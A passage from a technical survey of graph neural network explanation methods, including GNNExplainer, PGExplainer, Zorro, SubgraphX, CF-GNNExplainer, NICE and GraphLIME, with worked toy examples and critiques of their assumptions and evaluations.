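To make the search feasible, Ying and colleagues treat the subgraph as random, with each edge present independently with its own probability. The objective is then an expectation over many possible subgraphs. They replace it with a single run on the average graph, in which each edge's weight equals its probability:

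$$\mathbb{E}_{G_S}\big[H(Y \mid G = G_S)\big] \;\longrightarrow\; H\big(Y \mid G = \mathbb{E}[G_S]\big)$$

Ying and colleagues justify this step with Jensen's inequality, assuming that the function is convex, and call the result an upper bound. But a convex function's value at the average of its inputs is at most the average of its values, so the step would give a lower bound. They acknowledge that neural networks are not convex, and rely on the observation that the method often finds good explanations in practice.

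In the capped model, the replacement can overstate the expected output. If each red edge is present with probability 0.5, both edges have weight 0.5 in the average graph, and the output is 1. But one of the four possible graphs has neither edge and gives 0, so the expected output is only 0.75.

### The algorithm

The edge weights are $\sigma(M)$, where $M$ holds one unrestricted number per edge and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. A second mask weights the features in the same way. The pseudocode below leaves out implementation details and uses the same penalties for both masks.

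```
input: model f, computation graph (A, X), predicted class y
       steps T, learning rate r, penalties a and b, sizes k and q

M <- one random number per edge
F <- one random number per feature
repeat T times:
    m <- sigmoid(M);  s <- sigmoid(F)
    Z <- feature values drawn at random from the data
    p <- f(A * m,  Z + (X - Z) * s)
    loss <- -log p[y]
            + a * (sum(m) + sum(s))            # size
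            + b * (entropy(m) + entropy(s))    # push towards 0 or 1
    M <- M - r * gradient of loss for M
    F <- F - r * gradient of loss for F
return the k edges with the largest m
       and the q features with the largest s
```

The random values $Z$ let GNNExplainer score a feature whose value is 0, which Grad × Input can't do. Replacing the zero with values from other papers can reveal that the model relies on a word's absence. *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Spinelli, Scardapane and Uncini, 2021) describes GNNExplainer with plain multiplication instead, which loses this advantage.

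Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on four synthetic node-classification datasets in which planted patterns, such as houses and grids, determine the classes. They measured how well the mask separated the pattern's edges from the rest, and compared it with the attention weights of a separately trained GAT and the gradient of the loss with respect to the adjacency matrix. GNNExplainer did better than these alternatives by 17.1% on average and by 43.0% on Tree-Grid, the hardest dataset. They set the size of each explanation to that of the planted pattern, which a user would not normally know.

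These results measure plausibility, and it was not always clear what the correct explanation should be. For molecules in MUTAG, Ying and colleagues counted carbon rings as a correct part of the explanation. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, 2020) treated highlighting the rings as an error, objecting that they are common in both classes. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, 2021) counted highlighting them as a success for their own explainer. None of these judgements shows whether the model used the rings.

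### How the mask can mislead

GNNs usually train on graphs whose edges are either present or absent, so their response to an edge with weight 0.4 can be arbitrary. Consider the model in which IG credited an irrelevant gray edge, but with a stronger effect of that edge at partial weights:

$$y = \min\big(1,\ \omega_r(1 + 3\omega_g)\big).$$

With a small size penalty, a soft mask can have a lower loss here than a mask that keeps only the red edge. Weights of 0.577 for the red edge and 0.244 for the gray edge also give an output of 1, but their total size is 0.821, compared with 1 for the red edge alone. The gray edge therefore gets a positive score, as it did from IG. A strong enough entropy penalty on fractional weights prevents this.

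Thresholding the mask can also change the model's output. In the capped model, a mask that weights both edges 0.5 preserves the output, but a threshold of 0.6 removes both edges and the output falls to 0. GNNExplainer's loss is computed on the soft mask, so a low loss does not guarantee that the final subgraph is sufficient. The user has to run the model on that subgraph to check.

The penalties and the random start determine which of several adequate masks the algorithm returns. The table gives the loss in the capped model, with both penalties set to 0.1.

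| Mask ($\omega_1, \omega_2$) | Output | Loss with size penalty only | Loss with both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.222 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.239 |

With no penalties, any mask whose weights add up to at least 1 is optimal. The size penalty leaves only masks whose weights add up to exactly 1, and the entropy penalty leaves two of these, each keeping a different red edge. If the random start gives the first edge a slightly higher weight, gradient descent will tend to keep it and drop the second. A restart can reverse this. Both explanations are sufficient, but each makes the dropped edge look irrelevant, even though it would have worked just as well.

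When restarts disagree, as Di Mauro and colleagues found for trained GNNs, the reason may therefore be that the model has several sufficient subgraphs, rather than that optimisation failed. In this example, averaging many restarts would give each edge about 0.5, the same as IG.

Too large a size penalty causes a different error. With a size-penalty weight of 2 and no entropy penalty, the best mask for the capped model has a total weight of only 0.5, which halves the output. Ying and colleagues used the same penalty weights in all their experiments, but the right balance depends on the number of edges and on how quickly the model's confidence falls.

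The feature mask also gives each feature a single score for all nodes. A GraphSAGE model could use the word "protein" in the paper it is classifying but ignore it in the papers cited there, whereas GNNExplainer can only keep or mask the word in all of them. Even these shared scores may not be selective. Funke and colleagues found nearly uniform feature masks on CiteSeer and PubMed as well as Cora, for all four architectures they tested.

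Some of the difficulty may come from the model. Spinelli and colleagues suggest that GNNs with similar accuracy can differ in how easy they are to explain. They train a GNN by repeatedly fitting a GNNExplainer mask to a random node, adjusting the model to that explanation, and updating it for the classification task. GNNExplainer's loss started and ended lower on the resulting models, which were no less accurate. The method only helps users who can retrain the model, and the explanations describe the retrained version.

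### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer has to learn a new mask for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues instead train one network, PGExplainer, to score the edges of any graph the model handles. To explain a prediction for node $v$, it computes the score of edge $(i,j)$ from the final representations of $i$, $j$ and $v$:

$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\big([z_i;\ z_j;\ z_v]\big)$$

For graph classification, it leaves out $z_v$. During training, each edge gets a random weight that depends on its score:

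$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \varepsilon - \log(1-\varepsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1)$$

When the temperature $\tau$ is low, nearly all the weights are close to 0 or 1, and each is near 1 with probability $\sigma(\omega_{ij})$. PGExplainer averages the loss over several sampled graphs instead of computing it on one average graph, so the model receives fewer fractional edges. In the capped model, keeping each red edge with probability 0.5 no longer looks perfect, because a quarter of the samples give an output near 0.

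Because PGExplainer scores every edge with the same network, it must also give the edges to the two red neighbours the same score if those neighbours have the same final representation. It can't keep one edge and drop the other, and with a small size penalty it will tend to keep both.

Its loss also differs from GNNExplainer's in that it compares the probabilities of all classes with the original ones. In the small model, this loss is 0.582 for a single red edge and 0.665 for both, because keeping both makes the model more confident than it was originally. GNNExplainer's loss is lower for both red edges than for one.

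Once trained, PGExplainer needs only one pass to explain a new prediction, and Luo, Cheng and colleagues found it up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer. However, PGExplainer gives no feature scores, and it failed on Matuszek and colleagues' hand-built molecule model because it relies on final representations.

### Zorro

Zorro, a method from Funke and colleagues, tests only hard masks rather than soft ones, so the mask it returns is one it has tested. It starts with an empty explanation and repeatedly adds the single node or feature that raises RDT-Fidelity the most. It stops once the explanation preserves the predicted class in a chosen share of noisy inputs, such as 85% or 98%.

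One variant sets aside the nodes or features selected in the first explanation and searches the rest for another. In the capped model, it would return one red neighbour and then the other, so the user would learn that they are redundant.

On a GCN trained on Cora, with the 85% threshold, Zorro selected the equivalent of about seven words and reached an RDT-Fidelity of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for GNNExplainer. Zorro optimises this measure directly, so the comparison favours it. It also needs a lot of computation, since ranking Cora's 1,433 features with 100 noisy samples each takes more than 140,000 runs of the model before the first selection. To reduce the computation after that, Zorro considers only the ten best remaining nodes and the ten best remaining features at each step.

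Like GNNExplainer, Zorro selects the same features in all selected nodes. It also does not score edges. Because it adds one element at a time, it can miss elements that matter only in combination. For example, if a model's output depends on whether the number of red neighbours is even, and the noise makes each neighbour red half the time, fixing one neighbour does not help preserve the prediction until all the others are fixed too.

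### SubgraphX

SubgraphX, by Yuan and colleagues, searches for a connected subgraph by starting with the full graph and removing nodes one by one until the remaining graph is small enough. If a removal splits the graph, only the largest piece is kept. SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which removals to explore, mostly following branches that have scored well but also trying some less-visited ones.

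The score of a subgraph $G_i$ is its Shapley value, which averages its contribution over different sets of other nodes:

$$\phi(G_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{G_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

$P$ contains the subgraph, treated as a single player, and the nodes within $L$ hops of it. In the capped model, one red neighbour contributes 1 if the other is absent and 0 otherwise, so its Shapley value is 0.5, while the two together have a value of 1. SubgraphX can therefore detect that they matter jointly, provided the size limit allows both.

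This sum can rarely be computed exactly, so Yuan and colleagues average over 100 sampled sets. On molecules with about 25 atoms, their method took 78 seconds per explanation, compared with 16 for GNNExplainer. The method's Fid+ was 0.55, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. In another test, having the search consider high-degree nodes first for removal cut the time from 107 to 22 seconds but reduced Fid+ from 0.66 to 0.61.

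SubgraphX leaves a node out of $S$ by setting its features to zero and keeping its edges, because GNNs can be very sensitive to changes in structure. This avoids fractional edges but has the drawback that Funke and colleagues identified with using zeros. SubgraphX also requires a connected subgraph, which can force irrelevant nodes into the explanation. If a model relies on two nitro groups at opposite ends of a molecule, SubgraphX can include both only by including the atoms between them.

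### CF-GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer look for edges that are enough to preserve a prediction. CF-GNNExplainer looks for the fewest edges whose deletion changes it. Lucic and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{1}\big[f(v) = f(\bar v)\big]\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}} + \beta\, d(v, \bar v)$$

Here $\bar v$ is the node with some edges deleted, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}$ is the loss for predicting the original class, and $d$ is the number of deleted edges. The minus sign rewards deletions that make the original class less likely, until the prediction changes.

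The algorithm learns a soft mask but thresholds it at 0.5 in every step and runs the original model on the resulting graph. It returns the smallest deletion it found that changed the class, so the user knows that the explanation works when edges are fully removed and does not have to choose its size. The mask starts with the same value for every edge, which removes one source of disagreement between runs. On three synthetic datasets, the method found an explanation for most nodes, deleting fewer than three edges on average. When it finds none, the model may still depend on the edges, because the search follows gradients, which can vanish in a saturated model.

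The capped model has two smallest sufficient explanations, one for each red edge, but only one smallest counterfactual, which deletes both. If the model instead required two red neighbours, it would have one smallest sufficient explanation and two smallest counterfactuals. Whether a method gives a unique answer therefore depends on how the model combines evidence.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, optimise both properties together. They maximise a lower bound on the probability that an explanation $\xi$ is necessary and sufficient:

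$$\max\big\{0,\ P(Y_{\xi^c} \neq \hat y) + P(Y_{\xi} = \hat y) - 1\big\}$$

The first probability is that the class changes when the explanation is removed, and the second is that the class stays the same when the explanation is kept. In the capped model, a single red edge scores $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$, while the pair scores $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$.

Deleting edges can't reveal that a prediction depends on an edge's absence. If a model predicts "not red" because a node has no red neighbours, changing the prediction requires adding a red neighbour. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes several later methods that can add edges as well as delete them. One is *ATEX-CF* (2026), which combines additions and deletions for node classification.

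### NICE

Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), a different team from PGExplainer's, argue in *NICE* that soft masks have a flaw that better scores cannot fix. Multiplying a message by 0.5 makes it smaller as well as less informative, and the shrinking compounds across layers. In a three-layer linear GNN that only adds up neighbours' messages, a mask of 0.5 on every edge divides the predicted value by eight, even though the mask treats all edges alike.

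Their alternative mixes each message $m$ with random noise $\epsilon$ of the same length:

$$\tilde m = \sqrt{\rho}\, m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\, \epsilon$$

The message is intact at $\rho = 1$ and only noise remains at $\rho = 0$, but the expected squared length is the same for every $\rho$. NICE learns a small set of weights $\rho$ that keeps the predicted class likely across different noise samples. It then integrates gradients from full noise to this solution to measure how much each edge helped restore the prediction.

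On eight graph-classification datasets, NICE matched the expected explanations better than earlier methods, with an AUROC averaging 7.57% higher than the best baseline's. Luo, Yin and colleagues also compared masking and noise on the same edges. The table shows how much the support for the predicted class fell on two tasks about rings in molecules.

| Task | Perturbation | Expected edges kept | Random edges kept |
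|---|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count | Soft mask | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Rings-Count | Noise | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Rings-Max | Soft mask | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Rings-Max | Noise | 0.14 | 0.13 |

They take the smaller changes under noise as evidence that noise keeps the model closer to its normal operation. But the prediction was preserved almost as well when the kept edges were random. On these tasks, noise hardly distinguished the expected explanation from an arbitrary one, perhaps because it left intact what the model uses or because the model does not rely on the expected edges. Noise can also create unfamiliar inputs, since a random direction may contain negative values, which a ReLU never outputs.

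### Small changes to the graph

A learned mask can also change greatly after a small change to the graph. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, looked for small edits that change the explanation but not the predicted class. They added or deleted two edges in total, never deleted an edge from the original explanation, and kept the distribution of node degrees nearly the same. The table gives the average share of the original explanation's edges that were missing from GNNExplainer's new explanation of a GCN.

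| Dataset | Two random edits | Two chosen edits |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 34.55% | 64.80% |
| Reddit-Binary | 33.26% | 48.07% |
| OGBN-Products | 21.09% | 42.15% |

The problem also affects other explainers. On MUTAG, chosen edits replaced 64.8% of the edges PGExplainer selected. Edits chosen against mask-based explainers also replaced 53.5% of the edges a gradient method selected, while random edits replaced 17.7%.

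Random edits to the graph alone replaced about a third of the edges in GNNExplainer's explanations on MUTAG. Some of this change may be ordinary variation between runs, which could be measured by running GNNExplainer again on the unchanged graph. The chosen edits are also a worst case, because Li and colleagues kept the ones that changed the explanation most.

An explanation can change when the graph is edited and still be faithful. If a node in the capped model gains a third red neighbour, an explanation that highlights the new edge is just as sufficient as the old one. The model may also use different evidence to predict the same class after an edit. Deciding whether an explainer has failed therefore requires scoring both explanations for faithfulness on the edited graph. Still, two edits that leave the prediction unchanged could lead someone investigating a flagged account to a different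 conclusion about which contacts made it suspicious.

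## Why GNNExplainer often follows the sign of the gradient

GNNExplainer trains its mask by gradient descent, so at each step the derivative of the loss with respect to an edge's weight determines whether that weight goes up or down. In *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, He, Rafiey, Mishne and Wang asked how much of the finished mask edge gradients alone could predict. Their baseline, Positive Gradients, computes the edge gradients on the intact graph and scores an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. This takes a single backward pass, whereas GNNExplainer takes 100 training steps by default in PyTorch Geometric.

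### One linear layer

For a model with one linear layer, sum aggregation and no bias term, the two methods should give the same answer. Suppose the model predicts red when the logit is positive. With edge weights written in, the logit is

$$z = \sum_{u} \omega_u c_u, \qquad c_u = W x_u = \frac{\partial z}{\partial \omega_u}$$

so each edge's gradient is also its contribution. If the model predicts red for a node, the mutual-information objective keeps exactly the edges with $c_u > 0$:

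1. Maximising mutual information means minimising the uncertainty that remains when the model has only the subgraph. He and colleagues write this as the expected value of $-\log \sigma(z_S)$, where $z_S$ is the sum of $c_u$ over the edges in the subgraph.
2. $-\log\sigma(z_S)$ falls as $z_S$ rises, so the best subgraph is the one with the largest sum.
3. Adding an edge with a positive contribution raises the sum, and adding one with a negative contribution lowers it. The largest sum therefore includes every positive edge and no negative edge.
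4. Choosing among several subgraphs at random can't improve on this, because none of them has a lower loss than the best one.

Edges with a contribution of exactly 0 do not affect the loss. In the model with two red neighbours, one blue and one gray, the best subgraph contains both red edges and has a loss of 0.127, compared with 0.313 for the full graph.

Step 1 uses the probability of the predicted class instead of the full entropy, but both lead to the same subgraph here. The entropy of a two-class prediction depends only on how far the logit is from 0. Since the full graph gives a positive logit, the negative edges alone can't move the logit as far from 0 as the positive edges can.

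### Deeper models and joint effects

With more layers, an edge's gradient can change as its own weight changes. He and colleagues' second result covers edges whose gradient keeps the same sign, and it does not require the model to be linear. With all other weights fixed, if the gradient stays positive as $\omega_{ij}$ rises from 0 to 1, the logit keeps rising, so the best weight is 1. If the gradient stays negative, the logit keeps falling, so the best weight is 0.

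This argument assumes two classes, so that the logit and the probability rise together. With more classes, the relevant sign is the sign of the derivative of the predicted class's log-probability. An edge that raises the predicted class's logit by 1 and another class's by 2 has a positive logit gradient, but it can make the prediction less likely.

A more serious restriction is that the result treats each edge separately, while GNNExplainer changes all the weights at once. Suppose a two-layer linear model receives a message through edge $a$ from a node that itself has a red neighbour (edge $b$) and a strongly blue one (edge $c$). The rest of the graph contributes 2:

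$$z = 2 + \omega_a(\omega_b - 2\omega_c)$$

On the full graph, $z = 1$, and the gradients of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are $-1$, $+1$ and $-2$. Each edge's gradient stays the same when only its own weight changes, so the condition holds for all three edges. Positive Gradients keeps only $b$, which gives $z = 2$. But the best mask keeps both $a$ and $b$, which gives $z = 3$, because keeping $a$ raises $z$ once $c$ is removed. Without penalties, gradient descent from weights of 0.5 first lowers the weight of $a$, then raises it after the weight of $c$ falls below half that of $b$. GNNExplainer can therefore find a joint effect that Positive Gradients misses.

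Ying and colleagues designed a new explainer partly because edges can have joint effects. In some tasks, an edge matters only if another path completes a cycle with it, so the edges' separate contributions don't add up to their combined effect. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) calls this problem synergy, where a substructure contributes much more than the sum of its edges. The theory by He and colleagues may miss such dependencies, as they acknowledge.

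### Evidence against the prediction

GNNExplainer's size penalty adds a constant $\alpha$ to the derivative of the loss for every edge weight. In the two-class case, and leaving out the entropy penalty, gradient descent raises an edge's weight only if

$$(1-P)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \omega_{ij}} > \alpha$$

where $P$ is the probability that the masked graph currently gives to the predicted class. In the red, blue and gray example, weights of 0.5 give $P = 0.622$. The table shows the upward push on each weight, which is the left side minus $\alpha$, for $\alpha = 0.001$.

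| Edge | Edge gradient | Push at the start | Final mask | Final mask with target blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each red edge | $+1$ | $0.377$ | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | $-1$ | $-0.379$ | 0 | 1 |
| Gray | $0$ | $-0.001$ | 0 | 0 |

The blue and gray edges both end at 0, even though the blue edge is evidence against the prediction and the gray edge has no effect on it. Someone using the mask to review a flagged account could not tell a contact that counts against the flag from one that is irrelevant.

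He and colleagues address this by running GNNExplainer again with the other class as its target, as in the last column. Subtracting the second mask from the first gives $+1$ for the red edges, $-1$ for the blue edge and 0 for the gray edge. This recovers the sign of each contribution but not its size, so a blue neighbour with a value of $-3$ would also get $-1$. With more than two classes, there is also no single opposite class to use as the target.

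The entropy penalty mostly speeds up a mask weight's movement in the direction set by the gradient. Mask weights start near 0.5, where the derivative of the entropy is 0, so the prediction loss and the size penalty determine the direction of the first step. The entropy penalty then pushes the weight further in that direction. If the edge's gradient keeps its sign, the penalty only gets the weight to 0 or 1 sooner. If the sign changes later, the penalty can keep the weight on the side of 0.5 it first moved to.

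### Tests on synthetic graphs

He and colleagues compared masks by cosine similarity, which for two lists of edge scores $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_e a_e b_e}{\sqrt{\sum_e a_e^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_e b_e^2}}$$

The cosine similarity of two lists of scores is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other. When masks have no negative scores, a fairly high similarity can be unremarkable. In the four-edge example, a full mask, which keeps every edge, has a similarity of 0.71 to Positive Gradients. He and colleagues therefore included full and random masks in their comparisons.

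The negative-evidence task, which Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer introduced in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), closely resembles the red, blue and gray example. Each graph has 2,000 nodes, of which 10 are red, 10 are blue and the rest are gray, and a one-layer linear model has to predict whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. He and colleagues trained a model that did this perfectly. They turned off GNNExplainer's entropy penalty and set its size penalty to 0.001. They also raised the threshold of Positive Gradients to 0.001, because the gradients of gray edges were close to 0 but not exactly 0.

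The average similarity between GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients was 0.998. Subtracting the mask for the opposite class gave a similarity of 0.974 to the raw edge gradients. All coloured neighbours in this task count about equally, so recovering the signs is almost enough to recover the gradients. In a version with red, blue and green nodes, the similarity to Positive Gradients was again 0.998, but the raw gradients no longer marked edges to other colours as negative, because the model could learn the evidence for each class separately.

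In the Infection task, the model predicts how many steps a node is from the nearest infected node along directed edges. Each graph has 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected. He and colleagues trained a four-layer GraphSAGE with sum aggregation and ReLUs, which also reached perfect accuracy. The similarity between GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients on this task was 0.847.

This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because He and colleagues trained each mask for 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.003. Adam, the optimiser in PyTorch Geometric's implementation, typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step, so a weight that starts at 0.5 would end between about 0.43 and 0.57. With weights this close together, the similarity depends mainly on how many of the edges in the mask have positive gradients, and much less on whether GNNExplainer separated them from the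 others. The negative-evidence task avoids this problem because it used a learning rate of 0.5, chosen so that the masks would converge.

### Sign changes in trained models

He and colleagues then trained GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to five layers on eight real datasets, for a total of 120 models. Five datasets were for node classification (Cora, CiteSeer and the website networks Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin) and three for graph classification (MUTAG, PROTEINS and Graph-SST2, which consists of sentences). GNNExplainer's masks again resembled Positive Gradients. For one Cora paper and a two-layer GCN, the similarity was 0.957. Accuracies on the three website networks ranged from 24% to 65%, so some of those models had learned little, and the results there may not carry over to models that solve the task.

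To check the condition in their theory, they lowered edge weights from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and counted how many gradients changed sign. Only a small percentage did in node classification, with slightly more in deeper models, but almost all did in graph classification.

GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients can still agree when the gradient changes sign, because GNNExplainer starts edge weights at 0.5, the middle of their range. A path through the model that crosses an edge once contributes a multiple of $\omega$ to the logit, and a path that crosses it twice contributes a multiple of $\omega^2$. Suppose these contributions sum to $\omega^2 - 0.6\omega$. The gradient, $2\omega - 0.6$, is positive at 1 and turns negative below 0.3. It is still positive at 0.5, so GNNExplainer raises the weight to 1, and both methods keep the edge. If the sum is $\omega^2 - 1.4\omega$ instead, the gradient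 is positive at 1 but negative at 0.5, so GNNExplainer drops an edge that Positive Gradients keeps. Sign changes below 0.5 therefore don't usually make the methods disagree, but He and colleagues' counts include them.

Their explanation is that most sign changes in the gradient went from positive at full weight to negative at a lower weight, and that the penalties favour sparse masks of zeros and ones. GNNExplainer may then keep the edges with positive gradients at full weight and discard those with negative ones. This is plausible, but their analysis of the entropy penalty suggests that the outcome also depends on the gradient near 0.5, where the edge weights start. An edge whose gradient is negative at 1 but clearly positive at 0.5 would first move towards 1, and the entropy penalty would push it further that way. In a real run, the other edges also start near 0.5, which can change the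 gradient again.

It is also unclear whether the task itself causes the sign changes. The graph-classification models averaged the nodes at the end and used layer normalisation, which rescales each node's representation. Changing one message therefore changes the scale of the rest of the representation, which can easily reverse an edge's effect. Training the same models without layer normalisation would help to separate its effect from the task's.

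GNNExplainer's tendency to follow the sign of the gradient may also explain why Di Mauro and colleagues found that restarts often ranked the edges of the same graph differently. If the sign decides only which edges GNNExplainer keeps, the order of the kept edges depends largely on the random starting weights. Restarts could then keep the same edges and still produce weakly correlated rankings. But weak correlations would also appear if restarts kept different edges, so comparing which edges each restart kept would be a better test.

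### Layer by layer

When each edge has a separate weight in every layer, edge gradients in a linear GNN equal the effects of removal, as noted earlier. This is because every path through the computation graph crosses each layer exactly once, so it contains the weight $\omega_{ij}^{(\ell)}$ either once or not at all. With the other weights fixed, the output is therefore a straight line:

$$z_v = a + b\,\omega_{ij}^{(\ell)}$$

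Here $a$ is the total from paths that avoid the edge in layer $\ell$, and $b$ is the total from paths that use it. The gradient is $b$, and removing the edge from that layer also reduces the output by $b$, from $a+b$ to $a$. One backward pass therefore gives the same scores as layerwise occlusion, which removes each edge from each layer, one at a time.

ReLUs break this equality, because removing an edge can switch a unit on or off. He et al. extend part of the result by assuming that each ReLU is active independently with the same probability $\rho$. On average, an $L$-layer network then behaves like the linear one multiplied by $\rho^L$. This assumption is unrealistic because whether a real ReLU is active depends on its input, so the experiments are better evidence. On Infection, layerwise gradients and layerwise occlusion were very similar in all four layers.

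Splitting the output into paths can also identify the most important route to a node. A search by He and colleagues works backwards from the prediction and keeps the best-scoring continuation at each node. On Infection nodes with a single shortest path from an infected node, the search found that path 99.07% of the time, compared with 91.12% for an earlier method that averages over the entries of each representation.

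### Gradient size and independent evidence

If GNNExplainer mostly follows the sign of the gradient, its mask loses information about how much each edge matters. Suppose a node has neighbours with values $+3$, $+1$ and $-1$ in the one-layer model. The edge gradients are 3, 1 and $-1$, while GNNExplainer gives 1, 1 and 0. A user who wants a one-edge explanation can't tell from these scores which positive edge to keep. Keeping only the $+3$ edge preserves the original probability of 0.953, but keeping only the $+1$ edge lowers it to 0.731.

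The size penalty restores some sensitivity to the gradient's magnitude, because it removes edges whose gradient is too small to outweigh $\alpha$. Adam reduces this sensitivity by dividing each update by the gradient's recent magnitude, so the mask values of edges with large and small gradients change at similar speeds. Amara and colleagues found in GraphFramEx that edge gradients outperform GNNExplainer on some real datasets. According to He and colleagues, the reason may be GNNExplainer's insensitivity to gradient magnitude.

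The results of He and colleagues also affect how much weight to give to agreement between two explainers. Gradients and GNNExplainer rely on the same derivatives, so they can share an error. Consider the capped model with three red neighbours, $y = \min(1, \omega_1+\omega_2+\omega_3)$. All three gradients are 0 on the full graph, so Positive Gradients drops every edge. GNNExplainer starts with edge weights that sum to about 1.5, where the gradients are also 0. PyTorch Geometric's implementation removes any edge whose gradient is exactly 0 at the first step, so it drops all three as well. The two methods agree, but deleting the three edges together changes the output from 1 to 0.

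Other pairs of explainers overlap in the same way. He and colleagues show that EiG-Search, a 2024 method, scores single edges exactly as occlusion does when its baseline weight is 0. If two such masks are very similar, one can replace the other, which is useful when one takes much less computation, but the similarity doesn't test whether either mask is faithful. Deleting the selected edges as a group, and then the rejected edges as a group, would reveal the error in the capped model because it measures the output directly instead of relying on another derivative.

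## GraphLIME and other local surrogate models

Surrogate methods need only a GNN's predictions, not its derivatives, so they work even when the user can run the GNN but can't inspect it. Their faithfulness depends on which inputs they use and on how well their simple model fits the GNN's predictions on those inputs.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, the model for most of these methods. LIME can switch off words in a text as well as regions of an image. It fits its linear model, with weights $w$, to the classifier's outputs $f(z)$ on altered copies $z$ of an input $x$ by minimising

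$$\sum_{z} e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z'\big)^2$$

where $z'$ lists which parts are on and $D$ is a distance, so copies close to the original count most. A cap on the number of nonzero weights keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that no linear model may be faithful if the classifier is strongly nonlinear even near $x$. They suggest checking how well the linear model fits the samples.

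The width $\sigma$ affects the edge scores as well as the quality of the fit. In the capped model with two red edges, $y = \min(1, \omega_1+\omega_2)$, a linear fit with a constant term gives each edge 0.5, as IG does, if all four combinations of present and absent edges have equal weight. If copies with more missing edges have very little weight, the graph without either edge hardly affects the fit. Both scores then fall towards 0, which is the score each edge gets when edges are deleted one at a time.

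### How GraphLIME works

GraphLIME uses real nodes in place of altered copies. To explain the prediction for node $v$, Huang, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *GraphLIME*, proceed as follows:

1. Collect $v$ and every node within $N$ hops of it ($N = 2$ in their experiments).
2. Run the GNN and pair the features $x_i$ of each of these $n$ nodes with the model's prediction $y_i$ for that node.
3. For each feature $k$, build an $n \times n$ matrix $K^{(k)}$ of similarities between the nodes' values, using the Gaussian kernel $e^{-(x_{ik}-x_{jk})^2/2\sigma_x^2}$. Build a matrix $L$ from the predictions in the same way.
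4. Centre each matrix, so that its rows and columns sum to 0, and divide it by its norm. This gives $\bar K^{(k)}$ and $\bar L$.
5. Find the non-negative coefficients $\beta_k$ that best reproduce $\bar L$ from the feature matrices, and return the features with the largest coefficients.

Step 5 is a method called HSIC Lasso:

$$\min_{\beta \ge 0}\ \frac12\Big\|\bar L - \sum_k \beta_k \bar K^{(k)}\Big\|_F^2 + \rho\sum_k \beta_k$$

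The penalty $\rho$ pushes small coefficients to exactly 0. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how strongly two variables depend on each other by comparing all pairs of samples. It is large when nodes with similar values of a feature get similar predictions. With a Gaussian kernel, its true value is 0 only if the two variables are independent, so it can also detect nonlinear relationships.

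Write $r_k = \mathrm{tr}(\bar K^{(k)}\bar L)$ for the HSIC between feature $k$ and the predictions, and $s_{km} = \mathrm{tr}(\bar K^{(k)}\bar K^{(m)})$ for the HSIC between two features. Multiplying out the square gives

$$\frac12 - \sum_k \beta_k r_k + \frac12\sum_{k,m}\beta_k\beta_m s_{km} + \rho\sum_k\beta_k$$

The term with $r_k$ rewards relevance, because a feature that varies with the predictions lowers the loss. The term with $s_{km}$ penalises redundancy, because selecting two features that vary together raises the loss. *High-Dimensional Feature Selection by Feature-Wise Kernelized Lasso* (Yamada, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2012) introduced the method without dividing by the norm. *Ultra High-Dimensional Nonlinear Feature Selection for Big Biological Data* (2016) added the division because a larger raw HSIC does not always mean a stronger association.

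Suppose the neighbourhood consists of four papers and the features are two words:

| Paper | "protein" | "cell" | P(biology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Each column has only two distinct values, so the kernel widths cancel when the matrices are centred and normalised. The matrix for "protein" is the same as the one for the predictions:

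$$\bar L = \bar K^{(1)} = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&1&1\\-1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar K^{(2)} = \frac1{12}\begin{pmatrix}9&-3&-3&-3\\-3&1&1&1\\-3&1&1&1\\-3&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

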